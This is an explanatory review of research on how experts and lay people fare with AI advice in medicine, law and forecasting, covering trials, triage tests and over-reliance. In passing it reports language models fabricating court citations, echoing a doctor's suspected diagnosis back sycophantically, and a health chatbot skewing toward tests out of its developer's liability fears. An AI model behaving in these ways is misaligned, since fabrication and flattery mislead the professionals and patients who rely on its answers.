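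Later trials have found more benefit in pairing physicians with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, on treatment decisions, physicians using GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In the other (Everett et al., 2026), AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in either trial.

In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 US generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, drawn from a set of 100 based on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. The physicians had only conventional resources for two cases, could chat with GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use whatever they liked for the last two. Their plans improved with AI, but still scored below those of many AI systems working alone.

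The chat records suggest that the gap arose partly because physicians exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the AI on average, and then left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had included every recommendation it made, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the AI. Part of the gap may also come from the scoring, which often counted an action as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down. A busy physician may not write down, for example, that the patient should come back if symptoms get worse.

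In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that professionals who regularly make forecasts relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and that this made the professionals less accurate. The medical publisher epocrates reports that aversion to algorithms is strongest among people with high expertise. These experts were probably right to trust their own judgement over crude tools for most of their careers, but the habit does more harm when the tool is better than they are.

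### When a pair does better than either member

Researchers call it synergy when a person and an AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found no synergy on average. People did better with AI than without it, but the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone.

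Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They drew 1,955 results from 420 papers and measured effects in standard deviations to compare different kinds of test. Human-AI pairs scored 0.53 above people alone. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the pairs scored 0.35 below the person or the AI, whichever was better, compared with 0.23 below in the earlier analysis.

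AI agents searched for studies and extracted the data for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Still, two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion.

The arithmetic shows why synergy is difficult. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *c* the share of its wrong answers where the reader ends up right, and *r* the share of its right answers where the reader ends up wrong. The pair is then right in

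a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

of all cases. This is higher than *a* only if

c ÷ r > a ÷ (1 − a)

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%) and wrong in 92, a ratio of 7 to 1. For the pair to beat CORA, the physicians' success rate on its wrong answers therefore had to be more than seven times their failure rate on its right ones. They ended up right on 31 of the 92 wrong answers (34%) and wrong on 67 of the 644 right ones (10%), a ratio of about 3. The pair got 608 decisions right, 87 more than the physicians alone and 36 fewer than CORA alone. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 99.

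The physician, CORA or both were right in 692 decisions (94%), so the pair had the potential to do better than either alone. In 48 of these decisions the physician was right and CORA was wrong, but in 171 others CORA was right and the physician was wrong. The two kinds of disagreement must have felt much the same to the physicians. For such a pair to succeed, the human needs knowledge that the model lacks and has to recognise the cases where it matters.

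In most of these experiments, the physician and the model read the same written case, so the physician has little information that the model wasn't given. The physician can't examine the patient or notice that a frightened relative keeps answering the questions. Doctors in real clinics have more independent evidence, so the experiments may understate what they can add there. But they are also interrupted more often, which makes mistakes harder to catch.

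In an experiment on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, doctors and an AI did well together even though the AI was the weaker of the two. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first tested a treatment model on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations seemed better overall than the doctors' treatment decisions, but not in complex cases. They then gave complex written cases to 228 US critical care physicians and had five sepsis experts grade every possible treatment.

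Always following the model's single recommendation would have produced an optimal treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians without AI chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and those who saw the recommendation did so 56.3% of the time. The difference between the two groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.077), but physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did much better than they would have by always following it.

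Part of the reason seems to be that some physicians adapted the recommendation instead of accepting or ignoring it. Treatments in the study varied along two scales, one for fluids and one for drugs that raise blood pressure. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a treatment one step away from it on these scales, and such treatments were far more likely to be optimal than ones further off. A few physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians with AI chose exactly what it recommended more often than physicians without AI did, and by a similar margin whether the recommendation was good or bad.

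### Hurricane forecasters and lawyers

Few experts are better placed to check a machine than hurricane forecasters. They have satellite and aircraft observations and several rival computer models, and they learn within days whether the storm reached the predicted place. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025, and it ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, according to AFP's November 2026 article *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

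The model has nevertheless outperformed the forecasters who use it. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (September 2026), compares the model's forecasts with the center's official ones for the season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and did about as well on their strength. Forecasters see the models' output when they write the official forecast, so this is another case in which experts using AI did worse than the AI alone.

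Some of the difference may be deliberate. Forecasters tend to shift the official track gradually so that the public does not see it swing back and forth, and this can reduce accuracy when a model's sudden change is correct. An average over part of one season is also weak evidence about the rare storm on which a model fails badly and a forecaster might make the most difference. But because forecasters get fast feedback, they have a running record of how far to trust each model, which most doctors lack, and they can use it to lean more heavily on DeepMind's.

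Lawyers' most notorious AI error is much easier to catch. Language models sometimes invent court cases with plausible names and reference numbers, but anyone can look up a citation in minutes. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of court decisions that deal with invented material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

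People representing themselves account for most of them. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 worldwide. On 12 October 2026, the legal-data company Vaquill counted 1,492 entries for the United States, including 885 for self-represented litigants and 587 involving lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

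The errors extend beyond small firms and free chatbots. Some of the US entries list research products sold specifically to lawyers. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

These counts cannot be turned into error rates or show whether lawyers or self-represented litigants make the mistake more often, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared with AI. The database includes only cases in which a court noticed and discussed the problem, and Charlotin warns that the universe of fake citations is "necessarily wider". The outcomes recorded range from warnings to heavy penalties. US courts are over-represented because their records are easier to search.

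Robert reports 462 cases of invented citations in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. If that is right, lawyers have fewer invented citations to catch, and the decline is weak evidence that they have become better at catching them. Charlotin does not regard invented citations as a major problem, and the number of known cases is small compared with the amount of legal work that now involves AI.

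Even so, in each of the lawyers' entries, the lawyer had the evidence, skill and authority to catch the error, and usually the time, but didn't check.

### Deciding first and other remedies

One remedy is to have experts record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Gaube and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that doctors who ask a colleague for advice have usually looked at the case first. AI advice that appears at the start may instead lead doctors to look for signs that confirm it. Tennis officials made their calls before anyone consulted Hawk-Eye, and their overall accuracy stayed about the same once it could overrule them.

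Experts who record their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. This matters most for omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, which made up more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors in the tests by Wu and colleagues. A doctor who reads the AI's plan line by line will find the bad recommendations but may never notice what is missing. A doctor who has already drafted a plan may find the missing test there.

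The argument for having experts decide before they see the machine's answer is stronger than the evidence for it. The physicians in the CORA study all answered first, but when CORA contradicted a correct answer, they still gave it up a third of the time. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer at the start, so it cannot show whether answering first helped. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, diagnosis improved whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Committing to a wrong answer may also make it harder to abandon, which could explain some of the 61 cases in which physicians did not adopt CORA's correct answer.

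Experts who decide first should probably keep their decision from the AI as well. Language models tend to agree with the person they are talking to, so a doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis may get it back as what looks like a second opinion. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording the doctor's and the model's judgements separately before either has access to the other's, but its experiments did not test this safeguard.

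Gaube and colleagues also suggested showing AI advice only when a doctor asks for it. The trial in Pakistan worked this way, and the faulty recommendations still did considerable damage.

The evidence is better for warnings attached to individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians. They had again been trained in AI and received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score produced by three language models from different families and shown with a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw these cues did 7.6 percentage points better, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

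The design probably favoured the lights, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When models make the same natural mistake, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the light may well be green.

Giving experts more freedom to reason for themselves did badly in the sepsis experiment. Instead of one recommendation, some physicians saw two or three treatments to consider and others saw treatments to avoid. Those given options chose an optimal treatment 47.9% of the time and those told what to avoid did so 42.9% of the time, against 56.3% for those given a single recommendation. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the treatments to avoid was statistically clear. Several physicians found the list of options confusing, and many of those told what to avoid would have preferred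 to know what to do. Less directive advice does not necessarily make experts a better check on the machine, at least among specialists who already have a view of the patient.

### Loss of skill

All of these remedies depend on experts keeping the skill to disagree with the AI, and routine use of AI may weaken that skill. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point them out. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

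The doctors were experienced, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. But the study was observational, and the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before. The doctors may also have grown used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit that could fade faster than a lost skill could be regained. Either the habit or a loss of skill would be a problem for a hospital whose AI system goes down for a day.

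Younger professionals risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. In the data-science exercise, participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but understood their own submission less well. This result comes from a single session, and nobody yet knows how radiologists who have always worked with AI will compare with those who learned without it. The very experienced readers who resisted the false aneurysm alarms presumably learned to recognise harmless variations by looking at thousands of scans themselves.

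### What makes a check work

Some errors in AI-written legal work are harder to catch than others. Hicks describes four kinds. A lookup tool can show that a cited case does not exist. If the case is real but does not support the argument, someone has to read it carefully to find the error. A citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a decision, can show that a case has been overturned. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that the brief has conceded a point it should have contested.

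Software can do the first of these checks every time. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, lets developers check every citation in a brief against a database of more than 18 million citations and flags any it cannot find. The check doesn't depend on a lawyer becoming suspicious, and lawyers can use the time saved to read the cases. Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis cannot show that dividing the task caused the improvement.

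As the simplest errors become rarer, the remaining ones will be harder to find. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A brief with these errors still reads like ordinary legal writing and cites real cases. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. Reviewers who check only what looks wrong will therefore tend to do the least checking on the output that is hardest to verify and most needs it.

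Whether experts correct a machine's mistake also depends on how much work and risk disagreeing involves. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as probable cancer. The specialist has independent evidence and the skill to interpret it, but overriding the tool means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and accepting the blame if the tool turns out to be right. Agreeing means ordering a probably unnecessary biopsy, which few people will ever ask the specialist to justify.

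## What happens when untrained people rely on AI advice?

A specialist who recognises a harmless cyst behind an AI's cancer warning can overrule it, but someone at home with a sudden, severe headache can check a chatbot's advice only against what they remember about headaches. Some experiments find that lay readers trust AI too readily. In a large British trial, however, the main problem was that people often failed to get the right answer from the chatbot, and when they did get it, they often left it out of their own answers.

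### A trial with 1,298 people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. They gave each person up to two of ten written medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they were at home and it was happening to them. Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes two of the scenarios, one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and the other about a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led to their choice.

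Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario might involve. An answer counted as correct on conditions if it named at least one from their combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama 3 from Meta, or Command R+ from Cohere, which searches the internet before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the NHS's. Each group gave 600 answers.

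Bean and colleagues also put the full scenarios and both questions directly to the models, which makes it possible to see where correct answers disappeared:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
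| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. For example, if a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group would have. The control group was also better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

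The groups differed so little in how often they chose the right action that the differences could be due to chance. About 43% of all answers were right, more than the 20% expected from random guessing but still less than half. Both chatbot users and controls tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Bean and colleagues conclude on their project page that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". Their results on naming conditions support that, but those on what to do next, which matter more to someone deciding whether to call an ambulance, show no advantage with or without AI.

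### Where the right answers went missing

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversation with users, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, so they were not getting some of the information they needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

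These users had a full description of the case on their screens, including irrelevant details about the patient's life, as a real situation would. They did not know which facts mattered, and a doctor would have asked about the ones that did. Several users also narrowed the conversation with questions such as whether the symptoms could be due to stress.

Small differences in wording could have large effects on the advice. Two people given a scenario of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o recommended emergency care to the one who mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

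The models also caused some of the failures in the conversations. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave a British participant part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models mentioned one in about 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one, so users must have left out every relevant suggestion in at least about half of the conversations that contained any. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were on the list, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

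Like the patient with the mole, participants mainly lacked the skill to judge which of two or three plausible conditions fitted the symptoms in front of them. Some relied on the model's tone instead, like the participant who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Blind trust does not explain their mistakes, since one person could easily under-rely and over-rely on the model in the same answer.

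A few participants did better. One seems to have deliberately held back a piece of information, then checked the model's suggested conditions against it. This is a clever way for a lay user to create some independent evidence, though it makes the model's first answer worse. Another redirected a conversation about kidney pain after Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms.

Following the models more closely would have helped users only to a point. A user who copied down every condition in the model's replies would have named a relevant one about twice as often, but two-thirds of the list would have been wrong. On their own, the models chose the best action in only 56.3% of cases, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have taken the wrong action.

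The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. A longer list of conditions is more likely to contain a match, and the users, who listed 1.33 conditions on average, may have known more than they wrote. But the control group answered the same question under the same scoring rule and still did better than the users.

Two kinds of test without human users failed to predict how real users would do. The models usually reached the pass mark on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their scores were unrelated to which scenarios real people found hard.

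Users' own opinions were also a poor guide to how much the chatbots helped. People in the GPT-4o group were more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had just done worse at naming conditions.

### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now several generations old. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests but were unsure whether real users would benefit. No one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. One registered trial, which Syfrah lists as NCT07250516, gives lay people either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine to diagnose common illnesses, and its results should be a useful comparison.

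There is more recent evidence on the first loss, the one in conversation. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google study that ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026. In the study, 13,917 people described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Google's Gemini, and each person was randomly assigned one of five versions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before settling on a list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was 28% higher on average. There was no clear difference between asking the fixed questions that medical students learn and letting the model choose its own.

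For 517 of the conversations, the researchers compared the chatbot's list of diagnoses with lists from clinicians who had read the same transcript. The chatbot's list was more likely to include the diagnosis that the user later reported receiving from a health professional. The clinicians could not ask their own questions or examine the users, so this comparison does not show how the chatbot compares with a visit to the doctor. The users' reports may also be wrong, and the accuracy figures exclude people who never saw a professional.

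Lay users seem to leave out information that a chatbot needs at least partly because the chatbot doesn't ask for it. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that lay people valued a model that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's accuracy, not what its users went on to believe or do. They counted a list as accurate if the correct diagnosis was anywhere among its top five entries. A person who receives five possible explanations still has to decide which to take seriously, and Bean's participants chose poorly when given only two or three.

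### Experiments that find too much trust

Participants in Bean's trial had to act on a conversation with an AI. Experiments that instead show people a finished answer and ask what they think of it find that people trust the answers more than they should.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions, and four physicians sorted its answers into high and low accuracy. About a hundred lay people then rated a mixture of answers without knowing where each came from:

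| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Inclination to follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as inclined to follow them. In a separate experiment, people who tried to tell AI answers from doctors' were right about half the time, as they would be by guessing, and were as confident when wrong as when right.

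Physicians could rate each answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and answers rated mostly "maybe" were classed as "low accuracy", so an answer in that group was not necessarily wrong. The doctors' replies were also an imperfect standard, since they were quick forum posts, some full of typing errors. Another six physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing their source and found no significant difference in accuracy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that lay readers prefer bad advice to good. It is more worrying that readers accepted the low-accuracy answers as valid in 87% of their judgements. They had no case notes, second source or training, so they had little to help them spot a mistake.

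A study of legal advice found similar results. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, each with advice from either ChatGPT-4o or a lawyer. Participants who did not know the source were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice (7.23 on a nine-point scale) than on the lawyers' (6.74). A second experiment with 78 new participants found the same preference, but the difference was smaller (7.08 against 6.82). When participants could see the source, the two ratings were nearly equal, at 7.42 and 7.30.

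In a third experiment, 110 people could tell ChatGPT's advice from the lawyers' better than chance, so confusion about the source does not explain the preference for ChatGPT's advice. People may have found it clearer.

The study did not measure whether ChatGPT's advice was wrong, so it shows a preference rather than over-reliance. But one of its cases shows how hard an error would be to notice. A man asks about a ticket his father received under section 5 of what he calls the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT accepts the name and says section 5 covers obstructing the road. The lawyer presumes he means the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, where section 5 covers breaking an order that applies to a particular road. Both replies sound competent, and a reader who did not know the law would have to look up the statute to choose between them.

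In experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues, 2024), users overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations increased their confidence even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate.

By contrast, real evidence of an AI's competence may do little to increase people's trust in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser. In some versions, the adviser missed an invalid course and an AI assistant visibly caught it. Participants then trusted the adviser less, but they did not trust the assistant more. One session of course planning is limited evidence about medicine or law, but visibly catching an error is close to the kind of track record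 that Goldman thought novices should look for.

Outside the laboratory, people may be more likely to trust AI advice than to doubt it. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. It also cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. But most adults have much more practice judging moral arguments than judging whether a headache needs a brain scan, so they may be convinced by a bad reason for staying at home.

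These findings are more consistent with Bean's than they first appear. Someone who cannot judge an answer may accept it when it is complete and the only one given, but lose track of it when it is one of several suggestions in a long chat.

### Tests of chatbots as triage nurses

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. Under-triage, or under-referral, sends someone to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage sends them to more. When a chatbot makes either mistake, usually nobody corrects it before the patient sees the advice.

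OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published a test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. By varying details such as the patient's race and sex, they obtained 960 responses. For each response, the system had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

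In cases with a single right answer, the system was most accurate at intermediate levels of urgency. It was right 93.0% of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9% of the time when the patient should see one within 48 hours. In 33 of 64 responses about emergencies (51.6%), it recommended care that was not urgent enough, always an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. In 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%), it recommended more urgent care than they needed, mostly by one level and never the emergency department.

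The headline figure of 51.6% comes from only four written cases covering two conditions, asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In one asthma case, the system's response identified raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of inadequate breathing but treated it as less serious because the patient was still speaking in full sentences. In an extra test on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, none of the system's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. The system therefore seems to do better on dramatic emergencies than on gradual ones, which lay people are probably also less likely to recognise on their own.

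Accuracy was also lower without objective findings (54.6%, against 77.9% with them), and few people at home have laboratory results. Recommendations in borderline cases shifted more often when the message mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor (13.3% of the time, against 3.3%), although nearly all stayed within the acceptable range. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none when the researchers added normal test results to the same case.

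Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the test did not reflect how people use health chatbots, because it made the system answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. They ran the same cases through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in several formats. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models reply in prose, the rate rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but asked for a single letter, it was 21%.

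The 50% is less alarming than it looks, because every miss was advice to get care the same day, which two language models acting as judges had scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". A typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or could not be taken. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the prose replies recommended more urgent care depending on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. A physician who audited a sample of replies also doubted that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department.

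Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, but they point out that it had under-triaged only one of the four emergency cases when these were presented without the added variations.

Their objection is a convincing reason not to treat 51.6% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails people in emergencies. It is less reassuring about the advice itself, because a conditional plan depends on the patient owning a ketone meter, understanding the reading and carrying out the second half of the plan. Neither study included patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient because real users leave out symptoms, as Bean's transcripts suggest. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that real users can answer questions, and the *SymptomAI* results support this. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to have people hold the whole conversation, then record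 whether and where they seek care afterwards.

Other tests report lower rates, but they use different denominators. *Large language models for late-life depression* found under-triage in 10.0% of ChatGPT's responses, 15.6% of Gemini's and 22.2% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, with over-triage between 7.8% and 11.1%. Those are shares of all responses, while the 51.6% for ChatGPT Health is a share of emergencies alone. Its 33 missed emergencies were about 7% of its 480 responses to cases with one right answer.

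A review of dedicated triage tools, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% and over-triage rates between 8% and 29%. None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tools, but the rates came from groups of 126 to 877 assessments, which may be too few to reveal rare ones.

The review also offers limited evidence on whether patients follow such advice. In one study, the tool advised some users to seek more urgent care than they needed, and 60% of them intended to do so. In another, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

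### Evidence that lay users benefit

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence, from a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group of patients a chatbot to consult before seeing the doctor, and 17% of those patients used it.

The chatbot attached a caution to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The care patients received changed in the same direction. The share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Because so few patients used the chatbot, the estimated effects on those who did are much larger, with a 27-point fall in the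 share receiving a prescription and a 16-point rise in the share having a test.

Medicine costs fell, testing costs rose a little, and total spending stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that difference could be due to chance, and people may stay away for reasons other than feeling better.

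Antibiotics and traditional medicines are widely overprescribed in China, so the shift from prescriptions to tests may well have helped patients, though some of the missing prescriptions may have been necessary and some of the extra tests pointless. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's tendency to recommend tests over drugs partly to its developers' fear of legal liability, since a company can get into trouble for recommending a drug but is unlikely to for recommending a blood test. A patient who is told to ask about a test can't tell that the chatbot leans toward tests for everyone.

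Doctors found the patients with chatbot access easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but those patients were less satisfied with their visits and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

A lower-stakes use of AI is preparing for a doctor's appointment. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied 802 US adults who used a Google chatbot before seeing a doctor. One version guided users through their symptoms, what to expect and which questions to ask, and the other was a plain chatbot built on the same model. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of people who used the guided version felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain one. Clinicians who did not know the study's design also judged the guided conversations more thorough.

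Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it cannot show that either version was better than a handwritten list. The clinicians' ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with the patients' own. People who felt well prepared were not noticeably more likely to have had a conversation that a clinician rated highly, which again suggests that satisfaction is weak evidence of quality.

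In both studies, the patient went on to see a doctor, who could ignore a bad suggestion or act on a good one. In China, the effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Because the chatbot supported a professional's decision, the lay user mainly had to arrive with better information, which is much easier than deciding alone whether a headache can wait until morning.

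### People who cannot reach a professional

Many people use chatbots without a doctor's appointment ahead. Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of about 230 million people who discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. Some could see a doctor soon but prefer not to. Others live far from a clinic, cannot pay, or would have to wait weeks.

For someone in that position, the alternatives to a chatbot are a search engine, a relative or nothing, so a comparison with a good doctor is irrelevant. In Bean's trial, search in 2024 was better than a chatbot for naming conditions and equally good for choosing what to do. But the control group could use the NHS website, a free and reliable source in their own language, which much of the world does not have. The trial had no group that went without any help, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

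There is some evidence that AI's diagnostic advice is often accurate. Breda and colleagues cite studies in which older online symptom checkers had diagnostic accuracies of 20 to 40%. Their chatbot included the reported diagnosis among its five suggestions for 77.7% of the app's users, and for 72.6% of a separate sample of the general US population. The gap between the chatbot and the older checkers is wide, though the measures are not strictly comparable.

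Isolation also affects how much harm errors do. Needlessly telling a patient with a sore throat to see a doctor is a small mistake in a city with free clinics, but elsewhere the trip can mean losing a day's pay and a bus fare. Under-triage is worse still, because no receptionist or nurse will see the patient and reconsider. An app whose safest answer is always to consult a professional is least useful to people who can't see one.

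Much the same is true in law. Chen and colleagues cite research by Shah and Levy, who found that generative AI has substantially increased the number of people representing themselves in US federal civil courts. The increase alone doesn't show whether courts are hearing valid claims that people would once have had to drop, or whether more people have mistaken a chatbot's fluent argument for a good case.

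## Can an AI answer be made checkable for a lay reader?

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI self-diagnosis, points out that someone who asks a chatbot about a headache has little independent basis for checking the answer. Developers have tried to help with warnings, confidence scores, links and explanations. Some have built systems that withhold an answer or ask questions before giving one.

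A remedy can make readers reject more wrong answers simply by making them reject more answers overall. Suppose readers accept 80 of every 100 right answers and 60 of every 100 wrong ones. If a remedy changes those figures to 75 and 30, readers have become better at telling right from wrong. If it changes them to 60 and 40, readers reject 60% of wrong answers instead of 40%, but they also reject twice as many right answers as before.

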